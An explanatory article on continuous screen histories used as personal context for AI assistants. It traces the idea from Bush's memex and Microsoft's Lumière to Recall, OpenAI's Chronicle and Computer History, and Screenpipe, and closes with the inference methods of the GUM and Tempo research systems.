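# Continuous screen history as personal context for AI assistants

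## What is a continuous screen history, and where did the idea come from?

A continuous screen history is a stored record of what a person saw or did on a computer or phone, kept so that the person can search it later or an AI assistant can use it. Microsoft's Recall, a feature of some Windows 11 computers, saves a series of screenshots. OpenAI's Computer History, a feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac, logs clicks, typing and switches between programs. Both companies offer the record as a way to help people find things they have already seen and avoid explaining their work again to an assistant that starts each conversation without that context.

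Suppose a user types to an assistant, a little before noon, "send the draft to whoever I was discussing it with". The assistant can't tell from that sentence alone which draft or person the user means, and the current screen doesn't help if the user has since moved on to a spreadsheet. But suppose a log of the morning shows the user editing a file named "Funding proposal v3" at 9:40, switching at 9:52 to the workplace chat program Slack, exchanging messages there with a colleague, Priya, for a quarter of an hour, and answering an email from Tom at 11:10. "The draft" now very likely means the proposal, and "whoever" probably means Priya. The email to Tom may have been about the proposal too, and a log of only program names and times wouldn't show whether it was.

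The example is invented, but OpenAI advertises something close to it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI's New Computer History Feature Turns Your Mac Clicks and Keystrokes Into ChatGPT Memory* describes a launch video in which Dominik Kundel, who works with developers at OpenAI, had the assistant find the last document he had edited, check whether he had shared it with colleagues on Slack, and sum up his morning. OpenAI's help page *Using your computer and browser* distinguishes Computer History from a simpler function that attaches a picture of the current front window to a chat. Computer History is for requests about earlier work, such as finding yesterday's planning document, and it can use only the activity it captured.

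### The record and the conclusions

A screen history can consist of images, text, logged events or some mixture. One saved image of the screen is called a snapshot. Microsoft describes Recall as taking periodic screenshots of the active window and arranging them on a timeline. To make the words in these images searchable, the software also needs optical character recognition (OCR), which converts them to text. OSnews remarked that the "AI" in Recall amounts to OCR and image recognition.

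A program can log interaction events (clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps) instead of taking screenshots. It can read these events through the operating system's accessibility interface, which exists so that screen readers for blind users can find the buttons and text fields in a window. An example of an interaction event is "Pressed Send in Slack at 9:58".

Assistants usually work from memory files rather than the raw material. Memory files are text summaries of past activity that an assistant can load into a later conversation. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation for the screenshot-based forerunner of Computer History, describes background agents that condense screen captures and OCR text into plain text files, which the user can open and edit. A memory file for the invented morning might read "Worked on the funding proposal and discussed it with Priya on Slack."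 The next layer is the user model, a system's stored set of beliefs about a person. It might include the beliefs that this user writes funding proposals, that Priya is a close colleague, and that the user prefers chat to email.

The log of the morning can miss an event or misread a character. "Discussed it with Priya" can be wrong for a different reason. The log shows only an editing session followed by a chat, and the software assumed that the chat was about the editing. The two of them may have been arranging lunch. "Priya is a close colleague" requires a further inference, from one conversation to a lasting relationship. Confirming that every event in the log is correct would not show whether these beliefs are true.

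Computer History keeps its event files for up to 48 hours, according to IT Brief New Zealand, while the memory files stay on the computer until the user deletes them. So a mistaken summary can remain after the event files that would have shown the mistake are gone.

### From the memex to the Office Assistant

The idea of a machine to supplement a person's memory is older than the personal computer. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the United States' scientific research effort during the Second World War, described one called the memex in his 1945 essay *As We May Think*. It was a desk with screens in the top and microfilm inside that held its owner's books, records and letters. The owner could link items into "trails" and follow them again years later. Bush also imagined a tiny camera, worn on the forehead, for photographing anything worth keeping. Nobody built the memex, and its design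 was modest by today's standards, since the owner chose what to store and the machine did not use that material to infer anything about the owner.

Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, tried the idea on his own life around the turn of the century. For the project, which he and his colleagues named MyLifeBits, he digitised his papers, photographs and correspondence, and the team wrote software that saved new material as it arrived, including the web pages he visited and recordings of his phone calls. They presented the work as a fulfilment of Bush's vision. The main change was automatic capture, because for part of the collection Bell no longer had to decide what was worth keeping. The system's purpose was still to retrieve things when Bell asked for them.

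Another group at Microsoft Research was after the conclusions. Its Lumière project aimed to work out, from a user's mouse and keyboard, what the user was trying to do and whether help would be welcome. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (2013), in *The Lumière Project*, date its start to 1993 and its first demonstration to the Microsoft Office division to January 1994. (Their paper is from 1998; 2013 is the year of the online copy.)

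They first tested whether people could do the job. Volunteers with varying skill in Excel worked through a set of tasks after being told that an experimental help system would track their activity and offer advice. The help system was actually an expert in another room, who could see the volunteer's screen, mouse movements and typing but did not know the tasks. The experts were able to identify goals, but they were usually unsure about both the goal and which help would be worth giving. Sometimes they understood suddenly after a period of confusion.

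The volunteers took the expert's advice seriously even when it was wrong, and began experimenting with whatever features it mentioned. The expert saw this, took it as proof of a correct guess, and sent more advice of the same kind. Any system that learns from a screen history can get into the same loop, because the history includes behaviour that the system's own suggestions caused.

The Excel prototype treated the problem as one of probability. A specially modified version of Excel reported raw events, such as a menu opening or a selection of cells. A small pattern language combined these into observations with more meaning, for instance a long pause after scrolling, or "menu surfing". Experts had estimated how likely each observation would be if the user had a given goal, and Bayes' rule turned those estimates around. In its simplest form, for a goal *g* and an observation *E*:

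p(*g* | *E*) = p(*E* | *g*) × p(*g*) / p(*E*)

Here p(*g*) is the probability of the goal before the observation, and p(*E*) is the overall probability of seeing that observation. An action that is common under one goal and rare under the others therefore greatly raises the estimated probability of that goal, while an action that people perform whatever their goal barely changes it.

Older actions counted for less. For each kind of observation, the experts set a horizon within which it kept its full weight and a rate at which the weight decayed after that, sometimes given as a half-life measured in further user actions. This makes sense for guessing what someone needs now, but it would not work for the request about the draft, which depends on a conversation two hours and several hundred clicks earlier. The prototype also largely ignored what documents were about. Its roughly 40 problems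 concerned the use of Excel, so it had no way to connect a proposal with a chat about it.

The only lasting thing Lumière kept was a profile of the user's competence, which it updated as the user completed certain tasks or read certain help topics. This was a narrow user model in the present sense. The prototype separately estimated the probability that the user wanted help, and opened a small window only when that probability passed a threshold the user could adjust. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a short apology and closed.

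Little of this caution made it into the Office Assistant, best known for its animated paperclip, which shipped with Office 97 in January 1997. The Assistant covered far more goals, up to thousands in each program, but it considered only a few simple and recent actions and kept no lasting profile. It also did not estimate whether help was welcome. It showed the results of its inference only when a user asked, so that part of Lumière did not cause any interruptions people later complained about.

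Horvitz and colleagues also mention an easier method, asking the user. Their system could calculate which missing piece of information would be most valuable and ask for it, although the Excel work concentrated on watching. The assistant could also ask about the draft. Answering "Do you mean Priya?" takes the user a second or two, and a screen history has to improve on that, or at least lead to a better question.

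### The products, 2022 to 2026

The recent run of products begins with Rewind, a Mac app that appeared in 2022. 9to5Mac's *Rewind Mac app shutting down following Meta's acquisition of Limitless* (2025) describes how it recorded the text and sound that passed through a user's screen and speakers and let the user search them in ordinary language. Its makers advertised compression that could shrink more than 10 gigabytes of recordings to under 3 megabytes, enough to make it practical to keep everything on a laptop. In 2024 the company renamed itself Limitless and extended the record beyond the screen with the Pendant, a wearable microphone that records and transcribes conversations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among its investors, who put in more than $33 million in total, according to TechInformed (2025).

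Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, as Club386's *Windows preview includes contentious Recall feature after lengthy delay* recounts. Security researchers objected immediately, and on 13 June the company withdrew the planned general release and limited Recall to its volunteer testers. It came out in April 2025 as an opt-in feature of Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI. Microsoft says Recall takes screenshots periodically once the user chooses to switch it on, whereas heise online's *Eavesdropping as a Feature* gives the impression that the released version takes them on demand.

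According to GeekWire (2026), fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall a year after its release. In January 2026, the journalist Zac Bowden reported that Microsoft was rethinking the feature.

On 5 December 2025, Limitless announced that Meta had bought it. Rewind then ended, with an update switching off its screen and audio capture from 19 December. Limitless also stopped selling the Pendant, but promised existing owners in most countries support until at least 5 December 2026, under new privacy terms.

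OpenAI entered the field in April 2026 with Chronicle, an experimental addition to its coding assistant Codex for Pro subscribers on Macs. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* compared it with Recall but noted that it was aimed at a different audience, developers and other professionals who wanted Codex to understand how they worked. Chronicle relied on screenshots and lasted about four months. On 13 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it was replaced by Computer History, which records interaction events instead. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI calls this a rebuilt system, not a renamed Chronicle. It opened to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, and a week later to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Even without screenshots, it drew criticism. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature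 to Mac* likened it to a small keylogger, a program that secretly records what a person types.

In October 2026 the news site Windows Latest found an unlisted Microsoft app called Context Vault, codenamed Project Pantheon internally, in the company's online store. Huculak (2026) explains in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that users save web pages, files, screenshots, copied text, audio or video to it, then search the collection or ask an AI model about it. The app can also open the collection to other companies' assistants. It takes no automatic screenshots, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*, so it is not a continuous screen history. It is closer to Bush's desk, because the user decides what goes in and has to remember to save things. Priya's messages, for example, would be in the vault only if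 the user had thought at ten in the morning that they might matter by noon, and saved them.

Microsoft has not announced Context Vault, and Huculak found no evidence that it will replace Recall. The latest news is a short item, *Windows 11* (2026), published by the German site FinanzNachrichten on 9 November 2026. It reports that Microsoft apparently plans to extend Recall to more users after making some changes. This could well be a second-hand report of the Context Vault story.

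Bush's desk relied on its owner to interpret the record, and Lumière discarded most of what it observed. A current assistant can have both a long record and a language model to interpret it. Whether that is good for the user depends on three questions. The first is what the record allows a system to infer, from the meaning of "the draft" to a person's habits, relationships and aims. The second is whether those inferences are right, given that experts watching a live screen were often unsure. The third is who gains power from them, since a thief, an employer or the company that runs the assistant could use the same file that helps it find Priya.

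## What do today's products record, and where does the record go?

To give an assistant a screen history, software captures material from the screen, makes it searchable, stores it, and supplies part of it when the user asks a question. Recall does all of this on the user's computer. OpenAI's two designs, Chronicle and Computer History, capture and store the material on the computer but send it to the company's servers for summarising. Screenpipe, which began as an open-source project in 2024, keeps its record on the computer and lets the user connect an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to search it.

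### Recall

Recall saves nothing until the user opts in and registers a face or fingerprint with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, it then takes snapshots periodically, as long as the screen differs from the last snapshot. Reading a still page should therefore produce very few snapshots, while switching between windows could produce many. Maruccia reports in *Open-source tool decrypts all private data collected by Windows Recall* that the security researcher Alexander Hagenah puts the interval at every few seconds.

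Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how much of the screen a Recall snapshot contains. Microsoft's account of how its own staff use Recall describes screenshots of the active window, while the administrators' guide describes snapshots of the screen. The guide also describes a data-protection setting that cuts a confidential window out of a snapshot and keeps the rest, which would be of little use if every snapshot held only one window. It seems safer to assume that background windows can also be recorded.

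The computer then runs OCR on the snapshot, analyses any pictures in it, and adds the results to a vector database, which represents text and images as lists of numbers. Items with similar meanings have similar numbers, so someone can find a slide by typing "blue sustainability slide from last meeting" (Microsoft's example) without remembering the file name or the exact words on the slide. Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* warns that results may concern the apparent emotions of people in images, and that Recall may identify an athlete from a team jersey and its number. Recall does not use face recognition for either.

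Microsoft's Recall requires 16 GB of memory, 50 GB of free disk space to switch it on, and a neural processing unit (a chip for AI calculations) capable of 40 trillion operations per second. By default, snapshots can take up 25 GB on a 256 GB disk, 75 GB on a 512 GB disk and 150 GB on disks of 1 TB or more. When they reach the limit, Recall deletes the oldest first. Users can also set an age limit of 30, 60, 90 or 180 days, or none.

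Sources differ on how long Recall keeps snapshots if the user doesn't choose a limit. PC Gamer's *Windows Recall gets an export feature to let non-Microsoft websites and apps* reported in 2025 that Microsoft had changed the default from indefinite storage to 90 days. The Windows policy text in *Set maximum duration for storing snapshots used by Recall* also gives 90 days as the default. But Microsoft's help pages still describe no default time limit, with snapshots deleted only when their storage allowance is full. The change seems to have applied to new computers, so both descriptions could be right for different machines, and owners have to check the settings to see which applies to theirs.

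A search in Recall brings up a snapshot, and from there the user can copy text or reopen the document or web page. Recall's documented features are for finding things, and it doesn't write an account of the user's day. The collected snapshots are therefore closer to the raw material for a profile than to the "comprehensive behavioral profile" that Hagenah calls them.

The record normally stays on the computer. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* states that Recall saves and analyses snapshots without an internet connection and does not share them with Microsoft or anyone else. Recall encrypts the stored snapshots, but Hagenah has shown that another program can access them once the user has signed in.

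Recall has one official export feature, available only in the European Economic Area. Users there can export the last 7 days, the last 30 days or all of their snapshots for use by other companies' apps and websites. They can also turn on continuous export, which shares each new snapshot until they stop it, with a reminder every 30 days. An outside app can read the export only if the user gives it a code. PC Gamer notes that Recall issues this code once, and anyone who loses it must reset Recall and wipe the database to get another. With continuous export on, another company's assistant could in principle use a Recall history much as ChatGPT uses its own.

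Windows removes Recall by default on employer-managed computers. An administrator can make it available, but only the employee can turn on snapshot saving.

### Chronicle

Chronicle also began with pictures of the screen but kept them for much less time. According to OpenAI's documentation, it stored captures in a temporary folder on the Mac and deleted those more than six hours old "while Chronicle is running". The documentation does not guarantee that captures left over after the user quit the program would be deleted.

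Chronicle periodically started an "ephemeral" Codex session, a temporary one that ran in the background, separate from the user's own conversations. Chronicle gave it a selection of the screenshots, the OCR text, the times, and the locations of files on the Mac. The model processed these on OpenAI's servers and produced a summary, which Chronicle saved on the Mac as a plain-text Markdown file. OpenAI said it did not train on the screenshots and did not keep them after processing unless the law required it.

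If a Slack thread or a Google document was a better source, Codex could use the memory file to work out which one the user meant and then open the original. The summary therefore did not have to contain everything the user might need. In the funding proposal example, a line saying that the user had discussed the proposal with Priya on Slack would have been enough for Codex to find the right conversation.

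The method's background agents quickly used up a subscriber's Codex allowance, though, because they had to process images all day, even if the user never asked about them.

### Computer History

Computer History keeps the second half of this process but replaces the first. It records the user's own actions and "context exposed through the macOS accessibility system" (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*). According to Kaspersky's *Dear diary*, this context includes window titles, blocks of text, image captions in the browser and the names of buttons the user clicks. So the log can contain the text of a message that the user only read, even though OpenAI calls the entries interaction events.

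Kaspersky cites a test by digital forensics researchers in which two hours of ordinary use produced about 3,500 recorded events, or roughly one every two seconds.

The events first go into a storage area on the Mac reserved for the ChatGPT app. The app periodically sends them to OpenAI's servers, where a hidden Codex session summarises them, then saves the resulting memory file on the Mac. Kaspersky writes that the app deletes the raw events once the summary is ready, while Tarre says only that they are kept for at most 48 hours. Tarre also reports that events may accompany a memory file into a later chat, so some must remain after the summary is written.

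The memory files are unencrypted text, stored alongside the assistant's other notes in a folder that other programs on the same account can open. OpenAI's *Memories*, the documentation for the function that Computer History depends on, explains that Codex also writes memory files about its past conversations with the user. After a conversation has been idle for a while, Codex extracts what seems useful, such as preferences, recurring tasks and known pitfalls, and tries to remove passwords and other secrets. It can load these files in a new session unless the user has switched memory off for that conversation. The assistant may therefore be drawing on both what the user told it and what Computer History gathered from the screen.

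Recall and Computer History both store their records locally, but Computer History sends more of its data off the computer. It sends events to OpenAI's servers to be summarised, then sends the relevant part of a memory there again when a question in a chat calls for it. Kaspersky points out that OpenAI stores that part under the same rules as the rest of the conversation, and may use it to improve its models if the user's settings allow that. OpenAI's promise not to train on the record covers the event files but not passages that reach a chat. Deleting the memory file from the Mac later would presumably not remove the passage from the chat.

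Computer History is off until the user turns it on, and users in a company also need an administrator's approval. Users can exclude apps and websites, or restrict it to the ones they name. They can delete single entries or clear the last ten minutes, hour or day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes show that European and British business customers got access on 20 August 2026, the same day as Pro subscribers there.

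### Ten minutes in a memory file

MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* shows what one of these files looks like. The reviewer turned the feature on before writing the review, so the files describe someone writing an article about Computer History.

Every ten minutes, a new file appeared with a title, a description and a list of the apps in use, followed by a summary of a few sentences. In the published summary, the user worked on a draft in the note-taking program Obsidian, checked OpenAI's documentation in the Safari browser, exchanged a few messages with a colleague named Federico Viticci, and queued a screenshot for upload. It also records that the upload was still waiting when the ten minutes ended and that "no completed upload" was observed.

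The next list, headed "Important non-obvious context about the user", has six items, most of which would help an assistant find the user's files and understand their tools. One identifies the folder that held the draft, another gives the draft's file name, and a third explains that "MacStories Images" is the site's internal tool for uploading pictures. The Viticci item records only that a conversation with him was "briefly active during the writing session". The last item is a good guess and is worded as one. It describes the user's opening of the ChatGPT settings at about 10:08 as "likely related" to the article. Despite the heading, none of the six items describes the reviewer's character, tastes or plans.

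After the list, the file goes through the ten minutes again in more detail. The whole file is just under 700 words. An eight-hour day would produce 48 such files, or about 33,000 words if every interval were as busy. At the rate in the forensic test, each file would summarize about 290 events. These numbers come from different people's computers and are only a rough guide, but they show that the summaries are fairly long. The assistant has to pick out the few files relevant to a question.

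In the first few hours, Codex correctly answered the reviewer's questions about the day's work and the conversation with Viticci. The reviewer called these examples contrived and said the feature's real value would take longer to judge.

### Screenpipe

Unlike the Microsoft and OpenAI designs above, Screenpipe records sound as well as the screen. It saves both to a database on the user's disk, transcribes speech, and makes the result available to AI agents through an interface on the same machine. An agent can, for instance, search for everything containing "Priya" between nine and noon and get back the matching text with times and app names.

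This lets an agent search the recorded text directly instead of relying on a summary that a model wrote earlier. If a ten-minute summary left out the deadline Priya mentioned, Computer History could lose it once the events expired, whereas Screenpipe would still have her words. But Screenpipe also stores much more sensitive material, including the voices of other people on the user's calls.

Even when the record is stored locally, parts of it can leave the computer through an agent. If the agent uses a cloud model, the passages it retrieves go to that model's provider. Someone who connects an agent running on a local model can keep everything on their own computer. The choice of model, which the user makes when connecting the agent, probably matters more for privacy than where the database is stored.

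### Chosen collections, browser memories and single looks

Microsoft's unannounced Context Vault starts from what the user decides to save. In the test version, the user can save items through commands in the Windows file manager, a browser extension, or a "remember this" button in the app's chat, according to TecnoAndroid's *Project Pantheon, la memoria AI di Windows 11 che sfida Recall*. Unsorted items go into a general collection, and the app can also create themed collections by itself. TecnoAndroid gives the example of a technician who saves documentation, error screenshots and configuration files while tracking down a fault, and later asks which solutions turned up.

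The app can use AI models in the cloud, so it can run without the special chip that Recall needs. It also supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to outside data. IT之家's *不录屏的 Recall* reports that this lets Anthropic's Claude and the coding tool Cursor use the saved items. Microsoft has not published how long the app keeps these items or what any finished version would send to its servers.

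OpenAI's Atlas browser kept a narrower history, limited to web pages, for users who opted in. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company's servers summarised the pages a user visited, filtered out items such as bank details and medical records, and deleted the page contents immediately. The system kept the filtered summaries for up to seven days and used them to update a list of longer-lasting "browser memories". Users with recent Macs could have the pages summarised on their own machine instead.

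OpenAI's sample memories go further than the MacStories file. One describes a habit, regularly browsing two specialist tea sites, and another records that the user is "interested in and planning" a trip to Big Sur. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its browsing functions into the ChatGPT app. Browsing history did not transfer automatically.

Many other "screen-aware" features don't keep a history. ChatGPT's Appshot feature attaches the front window to a chat, along with any text the app makes available. On Android phones, Google's Gemini can answer a question about whatever is on the screen when the user opens the assistant. Neither can retrieve what was on the screen an hour ago, unless the user asked about it then and the answer is still in the chat.

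Agents that operate a computer look at the screen repeatedly, but only during a task. In *Here's how screenshots are becoming AI's window into your computers*, Shrivastava describes how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents examine screenshots to decide where to click next. Each recording in OpenAI's Record & Replay also covers only one task. The user demonstrates a procedure once, and Codex turns the recording into a reusable skill.

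The Mind Space feature on OnePlus and OPPO phones is closer to Context Vault. Shrivastava writes that it organises information from screenshots and lets the user ask Gemini about it later. This creates a lasting collection, but only of screenshots the user chose to take, such as one of a boarding pass.

It's less clear whether Apple's new Siri app keeps a screen history. MacStories found that on macOS Golden Gate it could answer questions about recent work about as well as Codex could. But an assistant with access to Messages and the user's files could answer the same questions, so this isn't evidence of a screen history. When the reviewer asked each to send Viticci the draft, Codex found the file and attached it, while Siri pasted the raw text into the message.

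The table compares the designs that build up a record. It gives their state in early December 2026.

| Product | What it captures | Where processing happens | How long it keeps the record | Default setting | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Snapshots; no audio | On the computer | Until the disk allowance is full or the age limit passes (90 days by default on newer machines) | Off; absent from employer-managed PCs | Preview, on Copilot+ PCs |
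| Chronicle | Screen captures; no audio | OpenAI's servers | Captures: 6 hours while running. Memory files: until the user deletes them | Off | Retired in August 2026; was for Pro subscribers on Macs |
| Computer History | Interaction events and text from the screen; no images or audio | OpenAI's servers | Events: up to 48 hours. Memory files: until the user deletes them | Off | ChatGPT app for Mac, on Pro, Business and Enterprise plans |
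| Screenpipe | Screen and audio | On the computer; a connected agent may use a cloud model | Under the user's control | Records once the user installs and starts it | Available as a separate download |
| Context Vault | Items the user saves | Can use cloud models; full details unannounced | Unannounced | Saves only what the user picks | Unlisted test app |
| Atlas browser memories | Contents of visited web pages | OpenAI's servers, or the Mac itself as an option | Page contents: until summarised. Summaries: up to 7 days. Memories: until the user deletes the related history | Off | Scheduled to end on 9 August 2026 |

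### What each method misses

Suppose the person writing the funding proposal watches a recorded talk in which the speaker shows a chart of past grants. Computer History can log the window's title, the site's name and the description under the video, but not the chart, because the accessibility interface passes on text and not video. Recall may well have the chart, if it took a snapshot at the right moment and the site doesn't block copying. Neither product records what the speaker said, except where captions show the words on screen, but Screenpipe could record both the chart and the speech.

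The same limit applies to still images. According to Kaspersky, when someone looks through photographs, the event log records the file and folder names but not what the pictures show. For a video call without live captions, it records only the window title. Computer History would therefore give a much fuller account of a lawyer's day, spent in email and documents, than of a photographer's. Even for text, Computer History depends on each program passing its contents to the accessibility interface, and the record will have gaps where a program does this badly.

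A log of typed text can include words the user deleted before sending. Computer History reads what a user types into a field as they type it. If the user writes Priya an irritated reply, deletes it and sends a polite one, the log may contain both versions. An error in the order of events could then lead to a summary in which the user sent the irritated one.

A snapshot records everything visible on the screen but not which part the person was reading. If the proposal fills the left half of the screen and a news site the right, the image contains both. It establishes only exposure, meaning that something appeared on the screen, whether or not the person noticed it, chose it or wanted it. An event log gives slightly better clues, since typing in the proposal suggests that the person's attention was there. But the log also includes text that nobody clicked on, and none of these products tracks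 the user's eyes.

Recall deliberately doesn't save private browsing in the main browsers, copy-protected video, or sessions in certain remote desktop programs, which display another computer's screen in a window. An employee who does everything through one of those programs could leave Recall on all day and have an almost empty timeline. Computer History also deliberately leaves out private browsing, as well as passwords that appear as dots.

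Other things never reach the screen. The user may have settled the budget with Tom by phone or written corrections on a printout, and no setting would have put either in the record. The statement in the MacStories file that no completed upload was *observed* is a good way to handle a small case of this. The upload may have finished a minute later, in the next interval, so "the user did not upload the screenshot" could have been false.

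## How does software turn a screen record into statements about a person?

Software usually has an AI model describe the screen in words, then has a model draw conclusions about the person from that description. The MacStories memory file stayed close to description, while two research systems from Stanford University infer much more. Their designers have published the steps and shortened versions of the prompts, so a reader can trace a conclusion back to the screenshots behind it.

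*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier system, the General User Model (GUM), which is designed to learn about a person from anything they do on a computer. A GUM consists of propositions, which are beliefs about the user written as sentences, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. While one of the authors was writing the paper, his GUM contained the propositions that he was writing the section on GUM (0.8), resolving comments from his adviser (0.7), and struggling with the technical evaluation (0.5). Unlike Lumière, GUM has no fixed list of goals, so a proposition can be any sentence the model generates.

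### From screenshots to a proposition

GUM takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. Qwen 2.5 VL, a vision-language model (one that accepts both images and text), then transcribes the screen, including the names of programs, tabs and files. It also describes what the user seems to have been doing across up to ten frames. In the paper's sample, the model transcribes the names of the file and function open in a programming tool and describes the user as "developing or debugging" an app.

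A privacy filter can discard this text. If it doesn't, the text goes to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that can't process images and so depends entirely on what the vision model wrote. The released software uses a smaller Qwen model by default, according to the project's website, General User Models.

The paper's main example is the lead author's habit of looking up ice cream recipes when he should be writing. Screenshots showed him switching between YouTube and Overleaf, a website for writing academic papers. The language model has to write down its reasoning before it states a conclusion. Here it wrote that the user "appears distracted", moving between a recipe video and occasional typing, and then gave the proposition "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." Shaikh and colleagues want the reasoning first because it gives the user an explanation to check and because models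 generally do better when they reason before answering.

The model also scores from 1 to 10 how much evidence supports the proposition, and GUM rescales this score to get the confidence. To avoid mistaking exposure for interest, GUM relies on a prompt instruction to score conservatively, because a person may only glance at a program that appears on the screen. Scores of 8 to 10 are for explicit, direct evidence of active engagement.

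GUM asks the language model to state its confidence in each proposition. Shaikh and colleagues found that this worked better than using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, which were too confident. But nobody can check the arithmetic behind a stated score, as they could with Lumière, which used Bayes' rule. The researchers suggest that a language model taking in new context can be "loosely interpreted" as doing something similar. The similarity is loose even in their own example, where the ice cream proposition has a confidence of 6 in the body of the paper and a support score of 10 in the appendix. These numbers may just be illustrations that nobody compared, and in a trial with email the scores tracked accuracy fairly well.

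Many propositions go beyond anything on the screen. When a user opens a wedding invitation from a friend, GUM can record the invitation with a confidence of 1.0. It can also infer that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, but with a confidence of 0.4 because no message mentions one.

The lead author also gave GUM his exercise logs and step counts as plain text files. GUM produced the proposition that he was "prioritizing their paper deadline over routine physical exercise", with a confidence of 0.6. The logs covered exercise and the screen showed a deadline, but the model inferred that he was putting the deadline first.

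### Revising earlier beliefs

If the ice cream enthusiast later sends recipes to a colleague during a meeting, GUM writes a new proposition about this and must then determine whether it affects any proposition it has already stored.

To compare a new proposition with stored ones, the software first runs a keyword search using BM25, a standard ranking formula. A stored proposition scores higher if it contains the search words, especially words that are rare in the collection, with an adjustment for length. A language model then sorts the results into propositions that are practically the same as the new one, on a similar topic, or unrelated. For a proposition about being distracted by ice cream recipes, "User might have a sweet tooth" counts as related and "User is a CS Ph.D. student" as unrelated.

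Keyword search is fast, which matters because each observation leads to hundreds of searches. But it can miss a belief that is worded differently. "User enjoys making frozen desserts" shares no useful word with "ice cream recipes", so GUM might keep both and never compare them. The researchers note that searching by meaning could replace keyword search.

If GUM finds a related belief, the language model receives the old and new propositions, together with their reasoning and the observations behind them, and writes a revised version. The paper gives these values:

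| | Proposition | Confidence | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing | 6 | 4 |
| New | User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting | 6 | 2 |
| Revised | User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes | 10 | 1 |

The message is evidence that the interest is more than a one-off, so some increase in confidence makes sense. But GUM also made the claim stronger. A person who is regularly distracted by recipes must at least sometimes look at them, so on the same evidence the revised sentence can't be more probable than the plain claim that he sometimes looks at them. GUM still raised its confidence to 10, the maximum. It also dropped the "appears" from "appears distracted" in the original reasoning, and the colleague may have asked for the recipes. The lead author confirms that he does have the habit, so the conclusion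 was probably right, but two episodes are weak support for a 10.

Revision can also reduce confidence when new evidence contradicts an old belief. A proposition whose confidence falls to zero stays in the collection for the user to see, but ordinary searches don't return it. GUM treats explicit feedback as another observation. For example, if the user gives a thumbs-down to a suggestion from Gumbo, an assistant built on GUM, the system writes a sentence recording the dislike.

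### How propositions fade

The decay column controls how quickly a proposition loses its place in search results. "User is eating ice cream" is useless by the evening, whereas "User is a Ph.D. student" may hold for years. The language model therefore gives each proposition its own decay score, α, and GUM multiplies the proposition's keyword relevance by a factor that shrinks with age:

adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−α × *k* × age in days), with *k* = 2

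A three-day-old proposition with α = 0.1 has its relevance multiplied by exp(−0.6), which leaves about 55%. With α = 0.6, the multiplier is exp(−3.6), which leaves about 3%. The paper gives "Author is debugging a memory leak" a decay factor of 0.6, and that bug may well be fixed three days later.

The paper gives "Author is a Ph.D. student" a factor of 1.0 and describes this as slow decay, but in the formula 1.0 produces the fastest decay. The proposition would lose half its weight in a little over eight hours and keep about 0.25% after three days. In the paper's description, a higher factor seems to mean slower decay, which is the reverse of its effect in the formula.

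Other parts of the paper are also inconsistent. The ice cream scores suit the formula, in which a higher score means faster decay. If GUM divides them by ten, the original proposition keeps about 9% of its weight after three days and the revised one 55%, which is reasonable because a habit lasts longer than an episode. Gumbo's prompt for scoring suggestions uses the opposite scale, from 1 for a suggestion that is immediately obsolete to 10 for one that stays useful in the long term.

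The documentation for the released code doesn't resolve this. General User Models' *Models API Reference* lists decay as a whole number and describes it only as a "decay factor". If the formula used that number without rescaling, a score of 4 would leave 0.03% of the weight after one day, so both the direction and the scale of the score matter. In General User Models' *Core API Reference*, the search function accepts a start and end time but lists no setting for decay, although the paper describes one. A developer who needs GUM to remember lasting facts would do well to test whether it retains one.

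Even if a low score means slow fading, permanent facts still fade within weeks. A proposition with the lowest score, rescaled to 0.1, fades to 55% after three days and to about 0.25% after thirty. A user's job probably remains easy to find, because new evidence of it appears every working day and GUM can revise the proposition. A peanut allergy that appeared once, on a form for a conference dinner, might be almost impossible to find a month later, because anything recent that mentioned food could rank above it.

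GUM also penalizes similarity to avoid returning several versions of the same belief. It selects propositions one at a time, scoring each remaining candidate as half its adjusted relevance minus half its similarity to the closest proposition already selected. A candidate with an adjusted relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. A less relevant candidate, with an adjusted relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1, scores 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, so GUM selects it first.

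### Tempo's four levels

GUM records both "is debugging a memory leak" and "is unhappy with their job" as propositions, without marking that the first is a passing task and the second may concern years of a person's life. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems of this sort capture what people are doing but not why. The paper's system, Tempo, arranges its statements in four levels, with long-term pursuits at the top.

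The lower three levels come from Activity Theory, a psychological account that classifies behaviour by its purpose. Operations are small steps such as a click or a scroll, actions are sequences of steps with a goal, and activities are patterns of action with a common motive. Sapkota and colleagues add a fourth level, strivings, from the psychologist Robert Emmons. A striving is something a person keeps working towards across different parts of life and, unlike a project, never finishes.

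Before Tempo uses the screen record, the user answers twelve questions about their roles, a typical week, sources of stress, recent changes in their life, and what matters to them in areas such as work, relationships and money. The questions don't ask for the user's goals, but the answers affect how Tempo interprets everything that follows. Tempo even includes the answers in the prompt it gives Google's Gemini 3 Flash to transcribe the screenshots.

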